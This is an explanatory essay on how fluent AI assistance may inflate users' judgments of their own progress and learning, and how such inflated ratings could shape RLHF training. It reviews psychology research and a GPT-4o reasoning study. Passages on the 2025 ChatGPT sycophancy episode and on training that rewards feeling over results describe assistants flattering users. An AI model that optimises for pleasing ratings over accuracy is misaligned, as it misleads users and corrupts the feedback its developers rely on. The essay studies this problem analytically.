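# How fluent AI assistance affects users' sense of progress and the feedback they give

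## What is being claimed, and which terms does it need?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, draft documents and write code, usually within seconds and in clean, confident prose. After a session, users judge whether the result is any good, whether they now understand the subject, and how much time they saved. They base these judgments partly on how easy the work felt. The judgments also matter beyond the session, because the companies that build assistants collect ratings from users and paid raters, and use them to train new models and choose between versions. If ease inflates the judgments, training could push assistants toward answers that make people feel they have made progress, whether or not they have.

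That concern is a chain of four claims:

1. Help from an AI assistant makes work feel easier.
2. The feeling of ease raises people's estimate of their progress above the progress they made.
3. People carry the inflated estimate into the ratings and self-reports they give.
4. Developers who train and evaluate assistants on those ratings and self-reports end up rewarding the feeling over the result.

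Perceived progress, the middle link in the chain, is the user's own estimate of what a session achieved in quality, learning, time saved or value.

Each link can hold while the others fail. An assistant that returns four hundred lines of unfamiliar code can make the work harder, because someone has to read them. A user may find a session easy and conclude that the assistant did the work. A student may wrongly believe she has mastered a topic and still mark an answer down for getting a date wrong. A developer may collect millions of ratings but train mainly on whether the code passes its tests. Sometimes ease and progress rise together, and the user's higher estimate of progress is correct. Ratings can also favor polished answers because people like reading them, even when no one has misjudged their progress. Proof that training on ratings makes a model more fluent and less accurate would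 therefore not establish the first two links.

For the early part of the chain, Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, similarly distinguishes the output a person produces with AI, their understanding, their self-assessed ability, and their calibration, meaning the match between confidence and accuracy. Koch proposes that with AI, output rises much more than understanding, self-assessment follows output, and calibration stalls or gets worse. Users with another way of knowing how good they are, such as expertise in the field or outside feedback, should drift much less toward overconfidence. The model covers only users' views of themselves, not whether errors in those views go on to affect a rating and then an assistant.

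### Judging one's own thinking

Metacognition is a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking. A reader is monitoring when she notices that she no longer follows a proof, and exercising control when she turns back a page. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a paper on learners' reliance on AI, points out that using a language model already requires both, since users have to decide what to ask, watch whether the responses serve their goals, and adjust. A mistake in monitoring usually affects what the person does next. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that users who feel confident or reassured are more likely to narrow their questions, leave the checking to the AI, and act on a tentative answer.

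Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in, recall or produce something. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* extends the list of mental operations to perceiving, categorizing, imagining and deciding. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* gives the example of a student who expects a good mark because the exam felt easy. Such inferences are sometimes wrong, but they are right often enough that people keep making them, so relying on the feeling is not always an error. Psychologists have run many experiments on when it misleads people.

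With an AI assistant, the feeling can come from text that is easy to read or from a job that takes less effort, and the two are easy to confuse. A terse one-line command can fix a computer problem with little effort and still be hard to understand, while a long, lucid explanation of the same problem can read easily and leave the computer broken. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) is concerned with ease of reading and describes the problem in economic terms. Fluent text used to take effort to write, so fluency was a modest sign of care. Generative AI can produce it with almost no effort, so readers who still treat fluency as a sign of care are relying on a much weaker cue.

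Two more terms name particular judgments that psychologists ask people to make. A feeling of knowing is a person's sense that they know an answer they failed to recall and could recognize or retrieve it later. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, give the example of someone who cannot recall the name of South America's highest mountain and has to say how likely they are to recognize it in a list. A judgment of learning is a person's prediction of how well they will later remember or use what they have studied. For example, after memorizing a set of faces and names, people rate their chance of producing each name when they next see the face. Unlike answers to a general question about satisfaction, both judgments are predictions that researchers can test afterwards.

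### A test of twenty questions

Overestimation is estimated performance minus measured performance. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* gives the example of a person who believes they got six out of ten questions right but got four. The same paper distinguishes overestimation from overplacement, which is wrongly ranking oneself above other people, and from overprecision, which is being too certain of one's answers. If one person in a group guesses three too high and another three too low, their average overestimation is zero although both are wrong. For this reason, *Unskilled and unaware* also computes the size of each person's error regardless of direction.

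Suppose a student takes a test of twenty questions alone and scores 10. She takes a second, equally difficult test with an AI assistant and scores 13. Before seeing the result, she guesses that she got 17. A week later, she takes a third, equally difficult test alone and scores 10.

The assistant raised the student's score by three, but she overestimated her performance by four. As far as these tests can measure, she learned nothing, since her unaided score did not change. Reporting only that "AI improved her results" or that "AI made her overconfident" would leave out part of what happened. If she knows her first score, she will also credit the assistant with seven extra answers when it supplied three.

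The gap between the 13 and the final 10 reflects a distinction between performance and learning that is much older than AI. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning by long-term retention or transfer to new problems, and performance by what people do during training. Assisted performance is a special case, because part of the ability that produced the answers belongs to the assistant. *Generativism* (2026) concludes that when a learner can generate an essay that looks like the work of someone who understands the subject, the essay alone cannot show a teacher that any learning took place.

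Overestimation is also incomplete, because it compares totals and so cannot show whether the student knows *which* of her answers are wrong. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, whatever their average confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often confuse sensitivity with the overall level of confidence. Comparing the share of right answers that a person gave with high confidence with the share of wrong answers that they gave with high confidence distinguishes the two.

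Suppose the student felt sure of exactly 17 answers. She may have been sure of all 13 right answers and four of the seven wrong ones, or 100 percent and 57 percent. Or she may have been sure of 11 right answers and six wrong ones, about 85 percent and 86 percent, in which case her confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. She overestimates her score by four in both cases. But if she rechecks the three answers she doubted, she finds three mistakes in the first case and one in the second.

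Both measures depend on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau note that the same person will appear more sensitive on an easy task than on a difficult one. An assistant changes how many answers are right, so a raw comparison of sensitivity with and without AI can mislead. Overestimation is limited by the maximum score, so a student whose assistant gets all twenty questions right cannot overestimate her score, however little she understood. As assistants improve, one would expect errors about the score to shrink for this reason alone, while errors about learning could remain as large as before.

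A satisfied user may also be thinking of time saved or value produced. Time saved is the time the task would have taken without the assistant minus the time it took with it, including time spent writing prompts and checking answers. The user never observes how long the task would have taken without the assistant. If our student spent thirty minutes on the assisted test and would have needed thirty-five alone, but thinks she would have needed an hour, she saved five minutes and believes she saved thirty. Value produced is what the result is worth to whoever has to use it. A memo written in ten minutes instead of sixty saves its author fifty minutes even if it has no value because no one needed it.

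Which of these quantities should count depends on what the person wanted. Someone translating a parking notice doesn't need to learn the language, so an unaided score of zero afterwards is no loss. For a student who will take an exam without AI, only the last 10 matters. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these aims the user had.

### From ratings to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions and have it generate two or more answers to the same prompt. People choose the better answer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, so that it can score new answers without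 human input. They then have the first model answer many prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) write a single record in the data as a prompt *x*, two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a label *z* that equals 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice, so a vote for the more accurate answer is recorded the same way as a vote for the more pleasant one, and the reward model learns whatever features correlated with being preferred. Lambert observes that the comparison still counts as usable data even if both answers are wrong.

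RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training, which limits how much the last link of the chain can explain. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. People's sense of progress doesn't affect that check. AI models also now supply many of the preference labels that once came from people.

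The remaining human ratings come from two groups. Annotator feedback comes from people recruited to judge answers, usually to questions they did not ask. User feedback comes from people who click a thumbs up or down, or pick one of two answers, while using an assistant for their own purposes. Cai and Li describe a trade-off between the two. A company can monitor its annotators and include test questions with known answers, but annotators may know little about the subjects of the prompts. Users are the best judges of what they were asking for, but they have no particular reason to rate answers carefully.

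The first two links apply unequally to these groups. An annotator may prefer an answer because it is easy to read, but she has no task of her own to make progress on, so she cannot overestimate how much time it saved her. If annotators favor style over correctness, that is evidence about how people judge what they read. Showing that fluency also affects users' sense of progress would require separate evidence.

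Carelessness is also a different problem from inflated judgment. Cai and Li model the chance that a user picks answer A as 1/2 + *η*(*p* − 1/2), where *p* is the share of all people who would prefer A and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 70 percent of people prefer A, a fully attentive user picks it 70 percent of the time, a half-attentive one 60 percent, and one who clicks at random 50 percent. Inattention therefore moves choices toward an even split, which weakens the signal without favoring either answer. But a perfect rater in this model is one who reproduces the preferences of people in general. If people in general prefer the answer that makes them feel capable, the most attentive users reproduce that preference most accurately, so collecting more clicks, or clicks from more attentive users, does not remove it.

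According to Lambert, some applications use user feedback to train later models, and others use it only to compare existing ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses at one company. An April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the other signals used in its training. Before a release, OpenAI also tests the new model with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A rating can therefore affect an assistant without entering the training data, by helping the company decide which version to release.

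### Showing that ease is the cause

The student's guess of 17 does not show that fluency misled her. She may think AI is nearly always right, or she may be optimistic about tests. Suppose she had guessed 14 after the first test, which she took alone. She would have overestimated by four there too, and the assistant would not have added to her error. Any study of overestimation with AI therefore needs the same measurement without AI. Even then, the comparison changes several things at once: what information people have, how hard they work, how long they take, and who does the thinking.

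A sharper test would vary only how easy the answers are to read. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive answers in either plain, well-ordered prose or clumsy prose, with the same facts and mistakes in both versions, and then record each person's real score, estimated score and rating of the assistant. If the easier prose raises estimated scores but not real scores, it has inflated perceived progress. If it raises both by the same amount, it has helped people understand, and they have correctly noticed the improvement. If it raises only the ratings, people like the prose better without thinking they did better, so perceived progress does not explain the higher ratings.

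Holding content fixed while varying fluency is hard. A longer answer usually contains more information. Deleting "probably" from a sentence makes it smoother but also changes what it asserts, so a reader who becomes more confident has been given some reason to. Layout and tone affect how much people take in, so some style contributes to the result itself. The cleanest manipulations, such as changing the legibility of a typeface, avoid these problems, but for the same reason they are very different from what an assistant does when it explains something well.

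## Why does information that is easy to process feel true and known?

People often sense that they know something before they can recall it. A quiz contestant, for example, may press the buzzer before the name comes to mind. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate this sense is. When participants could not recall an answer, they judged whether they knew it and then tried to recognize it. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the judgments predicted recognition fairly well. Many later studies agreed, and Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, describes the usual result as better than chance but far from perfect.

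Most of the evidence since Hart's early work on the feeling of knowing favors the view that people infer that they know something from cues such as how familiar the question sounds. These cues can change while knowledge stays the same, so ease could make people feel they are making progress when they are not. Hart thought instead that memory includes a monitor that detects whether an item is stored, which spares people long searches for things they never learned. Koriat compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists files without opening them. If Hart were right, an assistant could strengthen users' feeling of knowing only by teaching them something or by disrupting the monitor.

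### What comes to mind, right or wrong

Familiar wording in a question can make people feel that they know the answer. In Reder and Ritter (1992), *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, people practiced arithmetic problems and then had under a second to decide whether to recall the answer to a problem or work it out. Some problems used practiced numbers with a new operation, such as adding two numbers that participants had practiced multiplying. People often chose to recall the answers to these problems, although they had never learned them. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested memory for pairs of words. When participants had already seen the first word in an unrelated task, they felt surer that they knew the second, but did not recall it more often. Coming up with the second word themselves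 instead of reading it improved their later recall but did not make them feel surer. However, in a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, exposure to the answers also strengthened the feeling of knowing.

According to Koriat's accessibility account, people judge whether they know an answer by what comes to mind as they search for it. Someone trying to remember a name may come up with a first letter, a similar name, or the room where they heard it. The more of these fragments come to mind, and the more easily, the more strongly they feel that they know the name. They have no direct way to tell correct fragments from incorrect ones, so both strengthen the feeling.

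Koriat tested this on 30 students using strings of four consonants, such as TLBN. The students saw each string for one second, spent about 18 seconds naming colors, and then reported as many of the letters as they could remember. They also estimated their chance of recognizing the string among eight alternatives. Their estimates rose with each extra correct letter when the number of wrong letters was the same. They also rose with extra wrong letters when the number of correct letters was the same, in 19 of 20 comparisons. The students still predicted their recognition well overall. Koriat argues that people mostly remember studied material correctly, so the amount that comes to mind is usually a good guide to whether they will recognize it.

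In a later experiment, students felt almost as knowledgeable after giving a wrong answer as after giving a right one. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) tested 36 students on 95 general-knowledge questions, including many that tempt people into wrong answers. When asked for the first Roman emperor, for example, fourteen students gave a name, but none gave the correct one, Augustus. After each question, the students estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Their estimates averaged 95 percent after a right answer, 84 percent after a wrong one, and 59 percent after no answer.

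A stronger feeling of knowing went with better recognition on the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers, but not on the 37 misleading questions, which drew mostly wrong ones. On the misleading questions where students felt surest, they expected to get 94 percent right but got 31 percent, when guessing would have given them 25. The pattern was similar for misleading questions they had left blank. They had no answer of their own to defend on those, so their confidence must have come from whatever came to mind as they searched their memory.

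Koriat suggests that ease, rather than a direct sense of which answers were correct, explains the 11-point difference between the students' right and wrong answers. Right answers tend to come to mind faster than wrong ones, and people treat speed as a sign of correctness. On this reading, ease helped the students because the answers that came easily were more likely to be right.

The two accounts are compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first and the amount that comes to mind matters later, provided the question is familiar enough for the person to search memory at all. Someone who has just read an assistant's explanation of inflation would have both cues, because the next question about inflation would contain words she has seen and bring plenty to mind. If the explanation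 was right and she remembers it, she has good reason to feel that she knows more. If it was wrong, or if she kept only the vocabulary, she lacks that reason, like the students who were sure about the emperor.

### Predicting what one will remember

People also make judgments of learning by inference. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, sorts the cues they use into features of the material, such as whether two words are related; conditions of study, such as how many times the person saw the words; and internal signs, such as how easily the words come to mind. People can reason from the material and the conditions, as when a student expects to remember a word because she studied it twice. Internal signs affect her judgment without this reasoning.

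People don't weigh these cues well. In Koriat's four experiments with word pairs, people's predictions of their recall varied with the difficulty of the pairs about as much as their actual recall did, but people gave too little weight to repetition and study time. Koriat also describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which people studied related pairs until they had recalled them twice and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, although they had predicted the opposite. If people do the same when working with an assistant, a student will notice that a worked solution is clear but give too little weight to having only read it.

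People may predict that they will remember easy material because it feels easy, or because they believe that easy things are memorable. Mueller, Dunlosky and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *The font-size effect on judgments of learning* (2014). People predict that they will remember words in very large type better than words in ordinary type, but they recall both equally well. Psychologists had attributed this prediction to large words being easier to process, but Mueller and colleagues found that people recognized large words as words no faster than small ones. People who only read a description of the experiment also expected large words to be more memorable, as did participants who knew the size of the next word but had not yet seen it. Belief was therefore enough to produce the effect, though other experiments that timed how quickly people could identify words of different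 sizes suggest that the experience of ease also contributes.

How to correct the error depends on whether it comes from a false belief or from the experience of ease. A teacher can explain why a belief about what helps memory is false, but someone who knows that ease can mislead may still feel that they have learned an easy text.

Another objection is that these effects may not matter in real studying. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* calls it unfounded to assume that contrived differences in legibility will harm students' study habits. It recommends experiments on differences students actually encounter, such as how well a lecturer speaks.

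### Legible statements and judged truth

Experiments on truth ask people to judge the statement itself instead of their own memory. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read on the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are somewhat harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier ones true slightly more often, even though the color of the text has nothing to do with whether a statement is true.

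The color changes had a small effect, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, had a larger effect of about 0.49 standard deviations in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. The difference doesn't prove that ease of reading matters less than familiarity with the content, because no one has established that the color changes and the repetitions made the statements easier to process by the same amount.

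The color effect may also be less dependable than it once seemed. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested in two online experiments whether an unexpected switch from hard to easy reading makes a statement seem true. People read the high-contrast statements faster, as intended, but neither the contrast nor the switch affected judgments of truth. After combining their results with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may not be robust. Much more evidence supports the effect of repetition.

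Relying on ease is often reasonable. Suppose that nine in ten of the claims a person hears repeatedly are true, but only half of those she hears once. She will do well to trust the familiar ones, even if she can't remember where she heard them. But people are bad at telling where the ease came from. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) lists handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the sources of ease. None of these makes a claim more likely to be true, but the ease they produce can feel much like the ease of hearing something one already knows.

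The link between ease and truth is also partly learned. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught people to associate high fluency, or ease of processing, with *false* statements. People could learn this reversed rule, but less easily when the fluency came from repetition than from color contrast. Someone who meets enough false statements that are easy to process might in principle learn to trust that ease less, though probably more slowly for familiar claims.

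A well-known extension of this research has failed to replicate. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Ninety percent of the students who read the problems in a clear font got at least one wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in small, pale type. The researchers thought that difficulty in reading prompted people to think harder. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015), Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 replication attempts, covering about 7,000 people, and found that the hard-to-read font slowed people down slightly but made no difference to how many problems they solved.

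This failure undermines the claim that ease makes people reason carelessly, and so also the hope that an assistant could make its users think more carefully by being harder to read. Meyer and colleagues did not test the separate claim that ease makes people more *confident*.

### Fluent lecturers and difficult classes

A lecture is much closer to an assistant's explanation than a colored sentence is. In *Appearances can be deceiving* (Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues, 2013), students watched one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same person gave the same talk on why calico cats are nearly always female. In the fluent version, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke without notes. In the halting version, she hunched over a podium, read from her notes and stumbled. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember about half of the material, and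 those who saw the halting version predicted about a quarter. Ten minutes later, both groups remembered about a quarter.

*Great lecture*, in Times Higher Education, reported that the students also rated the fluent speaker as better prepared and more effective. The experiment therefore covers more of the link between fluency and feedback than the studies of legibility do. The fluent delivery raised both the students' estimates of their own learning and their ratings of the teacher, while what they learned barely changed. The experiment doesn't establish that the inflated estimates caused the higher ratings, since students could have liked the confident speaker for other reasons.

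A one-minute video is also a poor substitute for a course. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) noted that a fumbling lecturer might do real harm over a longer period if students let their minds wander or stop coming to class. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) used a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*. Students again rated the fluent instructor more highly, and test scores did not consistently differ. But those who saw the fluent version were not more confident overall about what they had learned. In one of the experiments, fluency led to overconfidence mainly among students who based their predictions on the instructor.

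Other results are mixed on whether fluent teaching improves learning or only confidence. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found that a fluent instructor raised students' confidence in their learning but did not improve it (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*). Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found that a fluent lecturer can also improve learning, in which case some of the students' extra confidence is justified (*Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*). Studies have found higher ratings for fluent instructors more consistently than inflated confidence, which suggests that people may reward fluency without misjudging their progress.

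In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues compared whole physics classes at Harvard. They randomly split 149 students into two groups for two classes near the end of an introductory course. One group attended a polished lecture, in which the instructor worked through the problems while the students followed along on a handout. The other group had the same material and handout but tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class, which covered a different topic. After each class, the students answered a short survey and took a multiple-choice test.

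Students scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after working on the problems themselves, but their feeling of having learned was about 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also enjoyed the class less, rated the instructor as less effective, and were less likely to want all their physics courses taught that way, so a department relying on student surveys would have chosen the method that taught them less.

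This is the most worrying result for anyone who trains assistants on ratings, because students felt they had learned more from the lecture when they had actually learned less, whereas judgments in the calico experiment were only inflated. It is weaker evidence that fluency is the cause, because group work also differs from a lecture in effort, social discomfort and familiarity. Deslauriers and colleagues attributed the result to the smoothness of the lecture, students' unfamiliarity with active classes, and the difficulty novices have in judging their own learning. The test also came right after class, so it measured what students had taken in, not what they would remember months later. An assistant that hands over finished solutions resembles the lecture, but one that asks the user to attempt a step first may resemble the group work and may get lower ratings.

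### Explanations people think they could give

People can also overrate their understanding of things no one has just explained to them. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote out, step by step, how a few of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and tended to fall further after a pointed question, such as how to pick the lock.

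To check whether participants had simply become more modest after a difficult task, Rozenblit and Keil ran the same procedure on other kinds of knowledge. The drop in self-ratings was much smaller for naming capital cities, and small or absent for describing how to do something or retelling the plot of a film. Natural phenomena, such as how tides work, produced a drop like the one for devices. The error is therefore concentrated in explanations of how things work, where a person can know roughly what something does and name several of its parts without being able to connect the two.

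The illusion was also larger for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people can work out a good deal about a bicycle while looking at it and mistake this for knowledge they have in memory. An explanation on a screen could mislead in the same way. While a reader has it in front of her, she can see every step, and each seems to follow from the one before. She may not find out which steps she could supply herself until she closes the window and has to explain it to someone else.

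This procedure shows that people initially overestimate their understanding and that trying to explain lowers their estimates. Unlike the lecture studies, it doesn't vary fluency, so it can't show how much of the original error came from ease of processing.

### Counting outside knowledge as one's own

Internet search is the closest precedent for using an assistant, since the user asks for an answer and gets it from an outside source. In *Searching for explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments. In the basic design, some participants looked up answers online to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain, without outside help, *unrelated* matters such as why there are more Atlantic hurricanes in August and September. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

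Because the later questions were on different topics, the searchers could not have learned the answers during the search. Fisher and colleagues also had the other group read the same web pages without searching for them, and the searchers still rated themselves higher, so the content of the pages doesn't explain the difference. Searchers also rated themselves higher when their searches turned up nothing useful, which suggests that the act of searching matters and not only the feeling of having found something. These results compare the two groups' self-ratings. They show that searching raised the ratings relative to not searching, but they don't measure how well either group would have explained the hurricanes.

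Ward addressed part of this gap in 2021 with eight experiments, in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*. Participants answered general-knowledge questions either from memory or with Google. Those who used Google then reported more confidence in their own memory and predicted higher scores on a second quiz without outside sources, but they did not do better on it. The extra confidence disappeared when Ward delayed Google's results by 25 seconds or had people write down their own answer before searching. Ward's explanation is that a fast search can give people the answer before they have found out whether they could have remembered it, while a delay or having to write an answer first makes them find out.

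Ward's finding about delay connects this research to fluency through the ease of getting an answer, which can be the same whether a page is written plainly or beautifully. The finding also suggests a testable prediction about assistants. For questions users might have answered alone, their confidence in their own knowledge should be inflated more when the assistant replies instantly than when it takes half a minute.

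Some findings in this literature have not replicated. The best-known example is from 2011, when Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that difficult trivia questions made people think of computers, as measured by how slowly they named the ink color of words such as "Google". A large replication project led by Camerer did not reproduce the effect in 2018. The experiment tested what comes to mind when people are stuck, so the failed replication isn't direct evidence against Fisher's or Ward's findings. Fisher and colleagues' result has held up better. Eliseev and Marsh reported in 2023 that people who searched for explanations again rated their ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

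*The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) extends the idea to language models. It defines the fallacy as treating work done with a model's help as evidence of one's independent competence. For instance, a person who publishes good code written largely by an assistant comes to think of herself as a good programmer. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to three features of these systems: users can't see how the output was produced, it reads fluently, and getting it takes little effort. Together, these make it hard to tell what the person contributed and what the model did.

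The paper proposes a mechanism and classifies cases, but does not test them experimentally. The search studies make the idea plausible, though the effect could be stronger or weaker with an assistant. A search engine returns pages by other people, and the user still has to find the answer and put it in her own words. An assistant can produce the finished essay, which gives her more to take credit for. But the outside help may also be more obvious, because she watched the assistant write it. A user who says "I can build a website now" may also mean that she can build one with the assistant, which is true. To detect the fallacy, researchers would have to ask users what they can do unaided and then test them.

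### Which findings carry over to AI use

The general account of how people judge their knowledge should be the safest to apply to AI assistance. It is based on studies of many kinds of task. Using an assistant doesn't give people direct access to what they have learned, so they will have to infer it, as Koriat's students did, from what comes to mind and how easily. The experiments on color and typeface are a much weaker basis for predictions about AI because their effects are small or disputed.

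Lectures and searches are better models of AI assistance, but imperfect ones. The lecture studies varied delivery while keeping the content fixed, but when an assistant's explanation is more fluent, its content is often better too. The search studies show that people can mistake access to information for knowledge, but mostly with trivia and short explanations. Neither group of studies covers the effects of months of use, when people have had time to find out what they can't do alone.

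The design of an experiment also affects where effects are likely to appear. Koriat notes that some differences in study conditions influence people's predictions when the same person experiences both conditions, but not when each person experiences only one. If fluency works this way, it should matter more to a rater who sees a smooth answer next to a clumsy one than to a user who has only seen smooth answers. Fluency could then bias comparisons of two answers, which supply much of the data for reward models, more than it biases a user's sense of progress in an ordinary session. This prediction comes from memory research and could be wrong for AI.

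Ease can also be a good reason to trust an assistant in general without showing which of its answers are right. Suppose an assistant is right 95 percent of the time and writes its right and wrong answers equally well. A user who believes every answer because it reads smoothly will be right 95 percent of the time. Her overall confidence is justified, but it lacks sensitivity because smoothness does not help her tell right answers from wrong ones. Koriat's students could get some help from ease because their own right answers came to mind faster than their wrong ones. That connection may be missing when someone else has written the text.

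Researchers sometimes apply the older experiments to AI too quickly. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* that features that make students rate an AI tutor highly may undermine its value for teaching, because students mistake fluency for understanding. To link fluency to overconfidence, they cite a 2005 paper by Koriat and Bjork, which found that people who study a question with its answer in view overestimate how easily they would produce the answer when it is gone. The same error could well occur with tutors, but the experiments used pairs of words rather than conversations. When Kobler and colleagues analyzed a dataset with ratings for each response, they found that satisfaction did not correlate with their measures of whether students used the tutor as its designers intended. Those measures cover behavior, such as asking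 for solutions, and do not include how much the students learned.

Their criticism of how researchers evaluate such tutors is better supported. Of ten recent papers that tested language-model tutors with real students, nine relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers on harms from digital technology. Only 21 dealt specifically with AI, and those also relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. When students report that AI has helped them learn, they are making the kind of judgment that was wrong in the physics classes, and their reports that it has weakened their thinking don't measure its effects any more directly.

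## Do people misjudge how well they perform and learn with AI?

People overestimate their scores on a test whether they take it with an AI assistant or alone. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups on 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants with AI saw each problem next to a chat window running GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and had to send it at least one message each time. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

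In the first study, 246 people working with AI scored 12.98 on average but thought they had scored 16.50. The study had no group working without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared these results with those of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems in earlier research by Jansen and colleagues. Those people averaged 9.45, which suggests that the assistant added about 3.5 points. In a statistical model of both datasets, the upward bias in people's estimates of their scores was about twice as large with AI as without.

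The second study is more informative because it had its own comparison group and promised everyone extra money for an accurate estimate.

| Average result | Without AI (207 people) | With GPT-4o (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 |
| Estimated score | 13.62 | 17.13 |
| Overestimation | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Confidence in right answers, 0 to 100 | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, 0 to 100 | 73.0 | 82.6 |

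The assistant raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so people with AI overestimated their scores by no more than people without it. The first study had found twice as much overestimation with AI, but that difference did not reappear. It may have come from comparing people in different studies, who had answered under different conditions. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, reports that people overestimated their performance with AI but omits that people without AI overestimated theirs just as much.

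AI users' estimates look worse when the same results are counted as mistakes. With AI, people got 6.7 problems wrong on average but thought they had got 2.9 wrong, so they accounted for about 43 percent of their mistakes. People working alone got 10.3 wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, or about 62 percent. Both groups underestimated their mistakes by about four, which is a larger share of the AI users' smaller total. The percentage may still be more useful than the four-problem gap to someone deciding whether finished work needs another check.

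Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group but dropped 43 from the group without AI and only five from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly. This weakens the comparison because those who remained in the group without AI may have been unusually careful, which could have affected both their scores and their estimates.

Sensitivity did not change much either. Fernandes and colleagues measured it as the chance that a person felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The average was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. The higher scores with AI did not bring higher sensitivity, even though people usually appear more sensitive on easier tasks, as Fleming and Lau warned.

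### Where the estimates came from

Participants in the first study also predicted their scores before they started. On average, they expected to get 15.96 problems right with the assistant's help, and after using it they thought they had got 16.50. Most of the overestimation was therefore present before they read any of the assistant's replies, which suggests that fluent text had little to do with it.

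Participants also overestimated the assistant. On its own, GPT-4o averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than people scored while using it, but participants thought it would get nearly 18. About 59 percent of them described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the problem and accepting the reply. For someone working this way, estimating their own score is almost the same as estimating ChatGPT's, and participants' estimates of the two were similar and too high. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated the benefits of a sham AI system, so belief in the technology must have been enough to raise their estimates.

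People did not think they were better at logic after the task than before it. Before the task, they thought they would solve 11.64 problems on average without AI, and afterwards they thought they would have solved 11.61. This is evidence against the LLM fallacy that Kim and colleagues proposed, in which users mistake the model's work for their own competence. The evidence is limited because the question told people to set the assistant aside, and they may have repeated their earlier number to be consistent. Still, users who can separate their own ability from the assistant's when asked have not simply confused the two.

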